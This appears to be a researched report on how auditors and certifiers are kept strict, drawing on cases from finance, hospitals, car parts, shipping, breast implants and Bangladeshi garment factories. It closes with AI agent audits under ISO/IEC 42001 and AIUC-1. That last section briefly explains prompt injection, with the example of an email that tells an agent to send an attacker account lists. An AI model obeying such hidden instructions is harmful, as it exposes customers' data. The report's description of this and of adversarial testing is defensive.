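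Clients of voluntary schemes can also leave. Plants in Gujarat needed an audit by law, and those in the reformed system filed reports about as often as the others. A forest owner who dislikes the auditor FSC assigns could move to PEFC or give up certification. Assignment should therefore be easiest to introduce where a government or a powerful group of buyers insists on the audit. A scheme owner acting alone might lose clients to a rival that still lets them choose their auditor.

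## Does checking the auditors keep them strict?

Most schemes that let clients choose their auditors also check the auditors' work, but some common forms of checking can't reveal a breach that the auditor saw but didn't report. The best evidence that checking can work comes from the United States, where auditors of listed companies seem to have become stricter after a regulator began inspecting them.

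### What each method can catch

If an auditor sees a blocked fire exit in a factory and doesn't mention it, an accreditor who reads the file will find a tidy report about a safe factory. Someone has to visit the factory to learn about the exit.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Office review of files | Skipped steps, unqualified auditors, audits that were too short | Breaches left out of the file, convincing fake evidence |
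| Witnessed audit | Auditors who don't know how to audit | Auditors who are careful only when watched |
| Unannounced visit to the client | Clients that tidy up for an audit | Problems that take days of testing to find |
| Back-check | Breaches the auditor missed or left out | Breaches the client has since corrected |
| Central review of every report | Copied text, weak reasoning, inconsistent decisions | Breaches left out of the report |

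Accreditors of ISO 9001 certifiers rely mainly on office reviews and witnessed audits. UNIDO noted that auditors can behave differently when watched, but it still thinks the two methods work well for well-meaning certifiers. That makes sense, since a witnessed audit tests whether an auditor can do the job properly, and a well-meaning auditor who is able to will usually do so unobserved. But in Isman's study of forest certification, certifiers reported more than twice as many major violations in audits that the accreditor inspected as in similar ones it didn't.

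The accreditors' rules make surprise difficult. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) requires the certifier to tell the client about the assessor's visit and get its agreement. The certifier isn't supposed to change the audit team, plan or length because of the visit, and must justify any change. A client that refuses without a good reason can lose its certificate, and it can't avoid the visit by switching certifiers. Assessors may not question the client directly, in case that affects the audit. That restriction keeps the audit closer to normal, but it also means assessors mostly see what the auditor chooses to look at.

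Accredia, the Italian accreditor, found a way around this for construction companies, which need ISO 9001 to bid for public contracts. During an office review, its assessor copies a few client files. Assessors then visit those clients, usually within a week, and compare the evidence in the report with what they find. They also check the auditor's travel and hotel receipts. The audit is already over, so the auditor can no longer do it more carefully. Accredia told UNIDO that these visits were much more effective than witnessed audits, especially when a complaint had prompted them, though it gave no figures. It also planned to send "mystery shoppers", companies that would apply for certification on its behalf, to see whether certifiers improperly offered consultancy.

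Statistics can help an accreditor decide where to send its assessors. The QuEST Forum, which runs a quality scheme for telecoms suppliers, collects the number of breaches each certifier reports per day of auditing. If a certifier's figure for the past 12 months falls below one threshold, its accreditor must investigate, perhaps with an office review. If it falls below a second threshold, the accreditor must visit one of the certifier's clients to check whether the latest audit was thorough. A visit makes more sense than a penalty, because a low figure may only mean that the certifier has good clients. But the count combines major and minor breaches, so a lenient certifier could stay above the thresholds by reporting many trivial ones.

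### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a share *f* of a certifier's passes are false, and a back-check always recognises a false pass. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of passes that are false | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 14 |
| 8 per cent | 36 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |

Real back-checks are less reliable. If they catch only half of false passes, the number needed at 8 per cent rises from 36 to 74. The certifier in the UKAS example has about three witnessed audits a year. At 8 per cent, there is only a 22 per cent chance that those audits include a client the certifier would normally have passed wrongly, and the auditors may be stricter than usual while being watched.

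Certifiers are especially hard to check when a scheme has many small ones. Suppose a scheme has 2,000 clients, of which 150 hold false passes. If they all belong to one certifier, 39 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a false pass. If 50 certifiers have 40 clients each, with three false passes apiece, the accreditor needs to check 25 clients of every certifier to have the same chance with each of them. That is 1,250 checks in total, about 32 times as many.

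Finding one false pass also doesn't show that a certifier is bad. A fairly good certifier with a false-pass rate of 2 per cent would have a 52 per cent chance of at least one being found in 36 checks. UNIDO therefore advises against basing a decision on a single company with a grade of 2. Telling good certifiers from mediocre ones takes even more checks, and small certifiers may not have enough clients for that.

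Deterring false passes takes fewer checks than measuring how many each certifier issues. A certifier tempted to issue a false pass has to weigh the chance that someone checks that particular client. In the earlier formula for when leniency pays, a chance of detection just above 6 per cent was enough to keep a licensee strict. An accreditor that checked a random tenth of 2,000 clients would exceed this with 200 checks, whether the clients belonged to one certifier or to 50. It would learn little about each small certifier, because it would have only a 28 per cent chance of finding any of the three false passes at a given one, but each false pass would still have a 10 per cent chance of being checked.

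The penalty has to be large for this to work, and small certifiers are a problem here too. A $100,000 fine won't deter a firm that has $20,000 in the bank and owners who can open another one next month. An accreditor can deal with this by requiring a deposit or by barring the owners as well as the firm.

### What happened when inspectors came for company auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It inspects auditors with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a PCAOB board member.

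The effect of inspection is hard to measure within the United States because every auditor of a listed company became subject to it. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used foreign companies listed there instead. The PCAOB was supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments wouldn't let it in, so Lamoreaux could compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who did the same kind of work without it.

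The auditors open to inspection reported serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating reported profits. They also issued more "going concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. The two groups had not differed observably before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection were already better. The difference appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that didn't. This is good evidence, though less convincing than a randomised experiment, because governments that admitted the inspectors may have made other reforms around the same time.

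The auditors may also have changed how they worked in general. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection. Auditors who only wanted their files to look good to American inspectors would have had little reason to take more care with these clients.

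Inspection also seems to have driven bad auditors away. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that created the PCAOB. Those that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by whether they had avoided the accounting profession's peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and by how severe their review and inspection reports were. Their former clients were more likely to receive going concern opinions from the next auditor. The act also brought other costs and duties, so inspection may not explain all of this. Still, a scheme that starts checking properly should probably expect to lose some licensees, which will look like failure if it measures success by how many it has.

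Both studies use going concern opinions as one measure of audit quality, and that measure is doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia used inspection data and found that audits with these opinions were more likely to have deficiencies. Auditors may issue the warning partly to protect themselves if the company fails. This weakens DeFond and Lennox's finding about the successor auditors, but not their evidence that worse auditors left or Lamoreaux's findings on control weaknesses and profits, which don't depend on the warnings.

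More evidence comes from audits of companies' financial controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that auditors with more deficiencies in their inspection reports later failed more clients' controls. Those failures appeared justified, which suggests the auditors weren't just becoming more cautious. Audit fees also rose. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* links more frequent inspection to more rigorous decisions among small and midsize audit firms. However, firms inspected every year also have more clients, and their size could explain part of the link.

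### A regulator that may be going soft

The PCAOB's recent inspection results look very good. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), inspectors found that the four largest firms had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 26 per cent of inspected audits in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent to 28 per cent and then to 5 per cent.

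The audits may have improved that much, but the regulator was also changing. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. Audit firms can challenge findings in a draft report before publication, and the post suggests that the board or the SEC removed some, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. The four reports had three different dates over about nine weeks, whereas the previous year's were all dated the same day, but that could have many causes.

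The blog post also calculates that chance alone would produce the four firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025 only about once in 14,000 times. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, but Logothetis said they aren't in a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. If inspectors chose easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in the auditors or in the inspectors' standards. Back-checking a random sample from both years would help show why the rate fell, as would publishing the draft findings.

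Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality control system (how it trains, supervises and reviews its own auditors) and to use individual files mainly to see how that system works in practice. He argues that a few selected audits reveal little about a large firm. He cites Marcum, an audit firm that American regulators accused of failures in supervision and documentation that stemmed partly from growing faster than its capacity allowed. A review of the whole firm might have caught the problem sooner than a review of a handful of files, and any certifier that expands quickly faces the same danger.

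But a quality control system can look fine on paper and still fail. Another of his own examples is the cable company Adelphia. Regulators alleged that its auditor flagged the audit as risky and appointed a special reviewer, but that this did not effectively influence the outcome. An inspector who looked mainly at procedures might have been impressed. In *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a PCAOB board member is hesitant to move entirely away from the current approach to file reviews, because they may be what improved audits most. Logothetis says the reviews will continue, though their number and focus will change.

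In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). This seems inconsistent with a plan to rely more on quality control. In November the PCAOB approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that includes an overhaul of inspections, and a $350 million budget for 2027 that still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The studies of the PCAOB's early years therefore describe a different regulator from the one that will inspect auditors in 2027.

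### Surveying the same hospital twice

American hospitals undergo something closer to a true back-check. To treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, a hospital must meet government conditions. Most hospitals show that they do by passing a survey that they pay a private body, such as the Joint Commission, to carry out. These bodies are called accrediting organisations, but they do a certifier's job because they inspect the client itself. State inspectors working for Medicare have resurveyed a sample of the same hospitals soon afterwards.

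The second surveys have repeatedly found serious deficiencies that the private surveyors hadn't reported, many of them in the building itself, such as poor fire protection. Some problems, such as a blocked corridor, may have arisen between the two visits, though a missing fire wall almost certainly predated both. Careful surveyors can also disagree about what counts as serious.

Medicare usually summarises the results with a "disparity rate", which is easy to misread. It divides the number of hospitals with a missed serious deficiency by all the hospitals surveyed again, including the good ones. Suppose state inspectors revisit 100 hospitals and find serious deficiencies in 30, of which the private surveyors had missed 24. The disparity rate is a tolerable-sounding 24 per cent, but the measure of how well the private surveyors do their job is the share of deficient hospitals where they missed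 the problem, which is 80 per cent.

### Reading every report before it goes out

HITRUST, an American organisation whose security standard is common in health care, makes the final decision on every certificate itself, however many firms it approves to do the testing. The client hires one of these firms to test its security controls. The firm submits its scores and evidence, and HITRUST's staff review them before deciding whether to issue a certificate.

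A central reviewer has an advantage over an accreditor that samples a few reports, because the reviewer sees every one. In the Delve case, each buyer saw only one SOC 2 report and had nothing to compare it with, but anyone reading all the leaked reports would have noticed the repeated sentences within an afternoon. A central reviewer can also spot a firm that gives every client nearly the same score.

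Central reviewers still depend on what the audit firm sends them. A genuine screenshot from the one server that the client had configured properly will satisfy a reviewer who doesn't know about the other servers. Verra's staff review every carbon audit, yet projects that claimed far too many credits still passed. Central review therefore works best alongside some back-checks at the client. It also needs enough reviewers, because if the number of reports doubles and the staff doesn't, each report gets half the attention, and a careful review can turn into a check that the form is complete.

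HITRUST reports that very few certified systems suffer a security breach. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the review works, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. If careful companies have a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, careless ones have a 4 per cent chance, and only careful ones apply, certified companies will be breached a quarter as often as careless ones even if nobody reads the reports. Some breaches also go undetected or unreported, and a certificate may cover only part of a company's systems. A fairer test would compare applicants that narrowly passed with similar ones that narrowly failed, using breach records that don't come from HITRUST or its clients.

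### Who checks the accreditor?

An accreditor has the same conflict of interest as a certifier, because the certifiers it judges pay its fees and suspending one costs it money. The temptation to be lenient is probably weaker for an accreditor, because each country typically has only one recognised accreditor for management systems, and a certifier can't change accreditor as easily as a valve maker can change certifier. But an international certifier may have some choice of where to seek accreditation, and losing a large one would hurt the accreditor financially.

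For ISO 9001, teams drawn from other accreditors regularly assess each member of the international arrangement. These peers know the work well enough to recognise a poor assessment, but they also know that the accreditor they criticise this year may help to evaluate them later. Since certificates from a lax accreditor count the same as anyone else's, all the members share the damage it does, much as licensees do when one of them is lenient.

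Peer evaluation hasn't made accreditors uniform. When UNIDO visited certified companies in Asia, those certified under four of the nine accreditors compared did well overall, while the results for four others raised concerns. UNIDO didn't adjust for differences between countries or industries, so a weak result may reflect weak companies more than a weak accreditor. Peer evaluators could find out by rechecking similar companies certified under different accreditors, but they would have to inspect the companies themselves, not just the accreditors and certifiers.

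The PCAOB avoids the conflict over fees because it is funded by a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, so an auditor can't reduce its income by leaving. But the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, so a change of government can still weaken inspections. ASI, FSC's global accreditor, depends on fees from certifiers and is owned by FSC, which earns more as the number of certificates grows. If a levy on clients funded an accreditor that published its random back-checks, outsiders could at least notice when financial or political pressure was having an effect.

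## When do liability, publicity and demanding buyers keep certifiers strict?

Accreditors check certifiers on behalf of people, most of whom never see the results. Sometimes the people a bad certificate would harm, or officials acting for them, pressure certifiers more directly. Carmakers have done this through contracts, port authorities by publishing inspection records, and injured patients by suing.

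### Carmakers and their suppliers' certifiers

IATF 16949 is the car industry's extension of ISO 9001. Its owner, the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), is a group of carmakers and national trade associations. A parts maker still chooses and pays its certifier, but it must pick one that the IATF recognises. The carmakers in the group accept no certificates from other certifiers, according to the IATF's rules (2017). A certifier that lost recognition would therefore lose all its business under the standard.

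Unlike ISO, the IATF has contracts with its certifiers. Five oversight offices hold these contracts and monitor the certifiers' work, as VDA QMC's *IATF Oversight Offices* explains. VDA QMC, which runs the German office, picks audits for its own experts to witness.

The carmakers also keep the number of certifiers small. Automotive Industries' *Process approach to quality* (2004) reports a cut from over 100 to about 50. Bureau Veritas (2025), one of the certifiers, counted 38 in October 2025, and VDA QMC's *IATF* now lists 41. IATF's *Latest News* (2026) records that one Chinese certifier split into four, which matches the increase. The 41 certifiers have issued more than 106,000 certificates, about 2,600 each on average, so most of them probably have a lot to lose and enough clients for an overseer to judge their work fairly.

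The carmakers' most unusual tool is a monthly rating of how well suppliers meet their customers' expectations. If a supplier's rating goes from green to red, its certifier must treat this as a complaint and start a process that can end with the supplier losing its certificate. The American oversight office, IAOB, sets the deadlines in *Requirements for handling performance complaints submitted through the IATF Complaint Management System* (2026). The certifier has 10 days to decide whether to suspend the certificate, 60 days to audit the supplier again and 80 days to restore or withdraw the certificate. It can't restore the certificate just because the carmaker has approved the supplier's repair plan. By contrast, ordinary ISO 9001 certifiers seldom hear from dissatisfied buyers.

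Even so, carmakers complained that the process was slow and certifiers' decisions were inconsistent. IAOB then shortened the deadlines in May 2026, and it now reviews the decisions and can ask for changes. The red-rating process also covers only some suppliers. About 22 per cent of the sites Bureau Veritas certifies fall under it, because they supply GM, Ford or PSA. China has 63,293 of the certificates, according to VDA QMC's *Statistics and data on the IATF*, but the Chinese carmakers BYD and Chery joined the IATF only in 2026.

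It is hard to tell whether IATF 16949 audits are stricter than ordinary ISO 9001 audits. According to CQI's *Standards and nonconformity in the automotive sector* (2021), more than 96 per cent of certified organisations had at least one breach, with an average of four per audit, most of them minor. About 6 per cent of Britain's 544 certified manufacturers, or roughly 33, were suspended for major breaches, so auditors don't pass everyone. But IATF 16949 adds many requirements to ISO 9001, so an equally strict auditor would find more breaches under it. The number of breaches also depends on how new the requirements are. NSF's *IATF transition and industry status update* reports that the average rose from 3.2 to 5.3 in 2017, as companies moved to the current version. A fairer test would compare how often the same certifiers report breaches of the shared ISO 9001 requirements in car-parts factories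 and in similar factories outside the industry.

Suppliers seem to take the car industry's certificate, IATF 16949, more seriously than ISO 9001. *How does IATF 16949 add value to ISO 9001?* (2020), based on 27 interviews in Spain, describes IATF 16949 as a "licence to operate", while ISO 9001 seems to have lost its value as a signal to carmakers. The interviews show what buyers demand, but they don't measure audit quality.

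It is also unclear how often the IATF has expelled a certifier for bad work. Its rules include a procedure for expulsion, but a contract can end for other reasons. LGAI Technological Center, for example, left at its own request in 2021, and its clients had to move to other certifiers (IATF, 2021).

Certifiers compete over the ratings. Bureau Veritas advertises that only about 10 per cent of its clients' sites supplying GM, Ford or PSA have gone through the red-rating process. A certifier can lower that figure by auditing strictly, but also by turning away weak clients.

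### A public record for the firms that certify ships

Ships need safety certificates from the country whose flag they fly. Many countries leave the surveys to classification societies, certifiers that the shipowner chooses and pays. When a ship calls at a port, local officials can inspect it and detain it if it is unsafe. This provides a second check that neither the owner nor the society has arranged.

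The maritime authorities of Canada and most of coastal Europe pool their ship inspection results under an agreement called the Paris MoU. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained 688 ships, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A detention counts against the classification society that certified the ship only if the society was responsible for one of the serious faults, so a crew's carelessness shouldn't harm the society's record.

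The Paris MoU rates every society with at least 60 inspections over three years. For a society with *N* inspections, it calculates two limits:

limits = 0.02*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*))

The 0.02 in the formula is a yardstick of two detentions per 100 inspections. The rest of the formula allows for chance, at a 95 per cent certainty level according to Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026). A society with more detentions than the upper limit gets a low rating, and one with fewer than the lower limit gets a high one. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections, which gives limits of about 1 and 10. It had 11 detentions, so its rating is low.

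| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.1 per cent | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.2 per cent | High |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6 per cent | Medium |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 214 | 7 | 3.3 per cent | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0 per cent | Low |
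| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7 per cent | Low |

The rating affects how often port officials inspect the society's ships. A ship can count as low-risk only if its society has a high rating. Low-risk ships can go two to three years between routine inspections, while ordinary ships get one about every year. Inspections and detentions take up owners' time and money, so an owner who picks a lenient society may lose both later. In most of the markets described so far, by contrast, an easy audit is simply good for the client. The European Commission can also fine a society or withdraw its recognition.

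Societies seem to care about the list. The Polish Register of Shipping, for example, publicly announced its high rating in *PRS once again among the highest-ranked recognized organizations*.

The record has weaknesses, though. Officials choose ships partly by risk, so a society with many old ships may look worse than its surveyors deserve. The formula also lets small societies get a medium rating with a high detention rate. One with 60 inspections could have three detentions, or 5 per cent, and still be rated medium. In 2025 the average rate of detentions attributed to societies was 0.43 per cent, far below the 2 per cent yardstick. Paris MoU reports a "measurable decline" in the quality of certain societies that hasn't yet affected the ratings.

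A new method will replace the formula in July 2027. According to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will get a low rating if its detention rate is at least twice the average. At the 2025 average, the threshold would be about 0.9 per cent, which would move the International Naval Surveys Bureau from medium to low. The actual threshold may differ, because the authorities are also changing how they attribute detentions to societies. The new method should be better at identifying societies that perform worse than the rest. But if all the societies became equally lax, the average would rise and their ratings would stay the same.

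Port inspections also miss ships that don't call at a port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships are passing through its members' coastal waters this way, and that false flags and fraudulent certificates are increasing.

### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so women with leaking implants sought compensation from its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as AP reports.

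EU law required TÜV Rheinland to assess the implants' design file and PIP's quality system, and to inspect the company periodically. It didn't require TÜV to test every batch. TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, so PIP could hide the industrial gel beforehand.

In 2017 the European Court of Justice held, in a German patient's case, that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim.

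A French court first ordered TÜV to pay about $6.5 million, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2015. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, sent the case back for retrial in 2018. TÜV said it had worked "diligently and in total compliance with the applicable regulations", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *German implant tester faces retrial*.

The later rulings went mostly against TÜV:

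- In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).
- In May 2021 a Paris appeals court found it negligent in awarding the certificates, as AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reports.
- In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, which their lawyers called a benchmark for other claims, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).
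- In 2024 the Court of Cassation held that a certifier could be liable for not making surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have revealed the defect. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise these rulings.

The European court agreed with TÜV that the general rules didn't require certifiers to make routine surprise visits. But on the facts of the case, the Aix court found that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. Mass-balance audits, like those for organic grain, are designed to catch such a gap.

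The 2021 award alone comes to at least €39 million, or about $47 million. In the earlier example, a certifier gained $6,000 by being lenient towards one client. A $47 million bill would outweigh that gain if the chance of paying it were above about 1 in 8,000. The certifier that signed also can't share the bill with the scheme's other certifiers, although they do share any damage to the mark.

But such an award deters a certifier only if the certifier expects it. The 2021 award came 11 years after the fraud was exposed, and two earlier courts had sided with TÜV. In 2005, anyone deciding how closely to examine PIP's purchases had little reason to foresee that outcome. Large awards, like large fines, are also a weaker threat to small certifiers that couldn't pay them.

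The EU also tightened its own supervision of the certifiers approved for medical devices, known as notified bodies. From 2013, teams from several countries and the European Commission re-examined them, and their number fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 as some lost their approval, had it restricted or gave it up. A 2017 regulation made every notified body reapply under tougher rules. It also requires surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. By early 2023 fewer than 40 notified bodies had been approved under it. Manufacturers faced long queues for certificates, and the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Stricter selection probably removed some bad certifiers, but it also left the EU with too few to do the work on time.

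### Binding contracts in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers. Clothing brands had relied on private audits for years. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, almost every mass-fatality disaster in the country's garment industry happened in factories that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected.

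Brands and trade unions responded with the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding contract. Factories no longer chose their inspectors, because the Accord appointed its own engineers. It employed 60 in early 2016 and was hiring nearly 40 more, according to its *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016). The Accord published a repair plan for each factory that included the engineers' findings. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.

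Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, reports that engineers had found 131,953 fire, structural and electrical hazards in 1,621 factories, an average of about 81 per factory. They had confirmed repairs to 97,235 of these hazards, about 74 per cent. The Accord had also carried out its main threat by cutting off 96 factories.

Anner argues that the contract forced brands to change how they bought clothes. The argument is plausible, since a brand acting alone could lose a cheap supplier to a competitor, while the Accord made all its members leave together. But after Rana Plaza many owners had other reasons to repair their buildings, and the figures don't show how many repairs would have happened anyway. They also give little information about factories outside the scheme. Researchers at NYU noted that the Accord and a similar North American programme covered only about 2,300 active factories, leaving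 out many subcontractors.

The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), whose board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions, took over the inspections in June 2020. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, objects that the RSC can't legally force brands to leave a factory that isn't making repairs, and reports that the RSC completed only 10 of 100 planned boiler inspections in one period. A separate contract, the International Accord, partly answers the first objection. International Accord's *RSC* explains that brands have agreed under this contract to fulfil their Bangladesh commitments through the RSC. But different organisations now handle inspections and legal enforcement, which could make it slower to punish a factory.

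By 30 September 2026 the programme covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord. Average progress on repairs was 81 per cent, but that average could include a factory that had fixed dozens of small electrical faults and left one stairwell without a fire door. Since January 2026 the programme's reports have also shown progress on specific hazards that matter most for saving lives.

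### Who can see the failure?

In the car, shipping and clothing cases, someone with power over a whole market could see bad results and act on them. Carmakers receive the faulty parts, port officials board the ships, and the Accord's engineers inspected the buildings. All three also imposed sanctions, although carmakers and ports mostly punish the client, which hurts the certifier only indirectly.

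The women with PIP implants had neither advantage. Each bought implants once, usually on a surgeon's advice, and none could tell what gel was inside. Lawsuits gave them some power over TÜV, but only after government inspectors had found the fraud.

Liability is much weaker where failures usually stay hidden. Suppose one false pass in ten leads to harm, victims who discover the harm win half of their cases, and each loss costs the certifier $1 million. If victims always discover the harm, the expected cost of a false pass is $50,000, far more than the $6,000 gained from leniency. If they discover it one time in twenty, the expected cost is $2,500, which is less than the gain.

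SOC 2 reports, organic grain and carbon credits are closer to the second case. A company may never learn that a supplier leaked its data, for example. Large buyers could still demand back-checks and share the results, much as ports do, but some failures would be harder to detect than a rusted hull. If a software company kept no record of when former employees lost access to its systems, an inspector can't determine the dates a year later.

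## Which AI audits are already sold under licence?

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or writing code. A company that buys one usually can't see how the supplier tested it or how often it goes wrong, so some buyers have begun asking for audits. Several kinds were available by late 2026, but only ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 audits seem to be open to multiple independent firms that don't own the standard.

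| Subject of the audit | Main example | Who may do the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A company's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiers, usually with approval from a national accreditor |
| A deployed agent | AIUC-1 | The scheme owner, together with audit firms it approves |
| Hiring software | New York City's bias audits | Any auditor independent of the employer and the software vendor |
| An underlying model or its developer | Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Organisations that the developer admits |

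No scheme yet appears to license firms to certify the underlying general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, on which other companies build their agents. Some legislators, however, want to license auditors of the companies that develop these models.

### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, applies the approach of ISO 9001 to AI. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them and check whether its own rules are working. Clients, certifiers and national accreditors have the same roles as under ISO 9001.

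The market is young. ANAB, an American accreditor, approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB approved in May 2025. The joint accreditor of Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

Some certifiers were therefore at work before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the standard written specifically for them. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that the standard adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop, use or offer AI. The new standard also covers conflicts of interest and technical expertise, according to iTeh Standards'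 *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). These requirements should help auditors find problems but will probably do less to make them report what they find.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a supplier manages AI risks, so it isn't evidence that any particular model is safe. If a supplier sells a customer-service agent, the auditor can confirm that the supplier has considered whether the agent might reveal private data, put a manager in charge of the risk and kept a record of incidents. The auditor doesn't have to try to make the agent reveal anything. Sensiba acknowledges that the standard doesn't measure whether an agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. A buyer also can't learn from the certificate how often the underlying model invents facts, or whether it could help someone plan a cyberattack. The supplier could switch to a different model and keep its certificate,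 as long as it managed the change properly.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 involves testing the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, owns the standard and launched it in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. One threat it addresses is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an email might tell an agent that handles customers' messages to send the attacker a list of accounts.

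| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from security executives and researchers |
| Approving audit firms | AIUC |
| Collecting evidence about the client's controls | An audit firm chosen by the client |
| Attacking the agent in technical tests | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Arranging the linked insurance | AIUC, for insurers that pay the claims |

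Licensing out is therefore only partial. AIUC shares evidence-gathering with other firms but decides every case itself, much as HITRUST does. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the audit firm is responsible for testing. But Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC approved, announced that AIUC would run the tests and issue the certificates while Schellman collected evidence and wrote reports. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise offers only the audit of a client's policies, processes and controls.

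An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. The client first chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client can decide what the certificate will cover. A company could certify a simple agent that answers questions and leave out a riskier one that can move money. Once the agent is chosen, the audit firm reviews code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent over several rounds.

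The certificate lasts a year, but AIUC repeats the technical tests and updates the standard every quarter. This improves on the yearly visit most ISO 9001 clients get, because agents and the methods of attacking them change quickly. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, and no stated period for repairs. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

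KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained a certificate for an agent that interviews its staff about their expertise. CFO Dive reports that the agent underwent more than 900 tests, which KPMG says revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. The tests could still have missed a rare fault. If an agent made a serious mistake once in every 1,000 conversations, and the tests resembled ordinary conversations, 900 tests would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding no serious mistakes. AIUC's tests are deliberately hostile, which should expose faults sooner, but real attackers will also try things the testers didn't think of. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG in the United States, said the certificate doesn't eliminate risk.

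Some requirements may not involve attacking the agent. Zeltser says documents alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society categories, where auditors have to rely more on judgement. Mindgard says safety requires hostile testing, but doesn't say the same about effects on society. If Zeltser is right, audits would most easily drift into checklists in those two categories.

### Who approves AIUC-1's auditors?

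Schellman was the only approved audit firm in February 2026. Sensiba later announced its own provisional approval and named Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other members of the group. Sensiba says it received full approval in November (Sensiba, 2026). With BSI, that makes at least seven firms.

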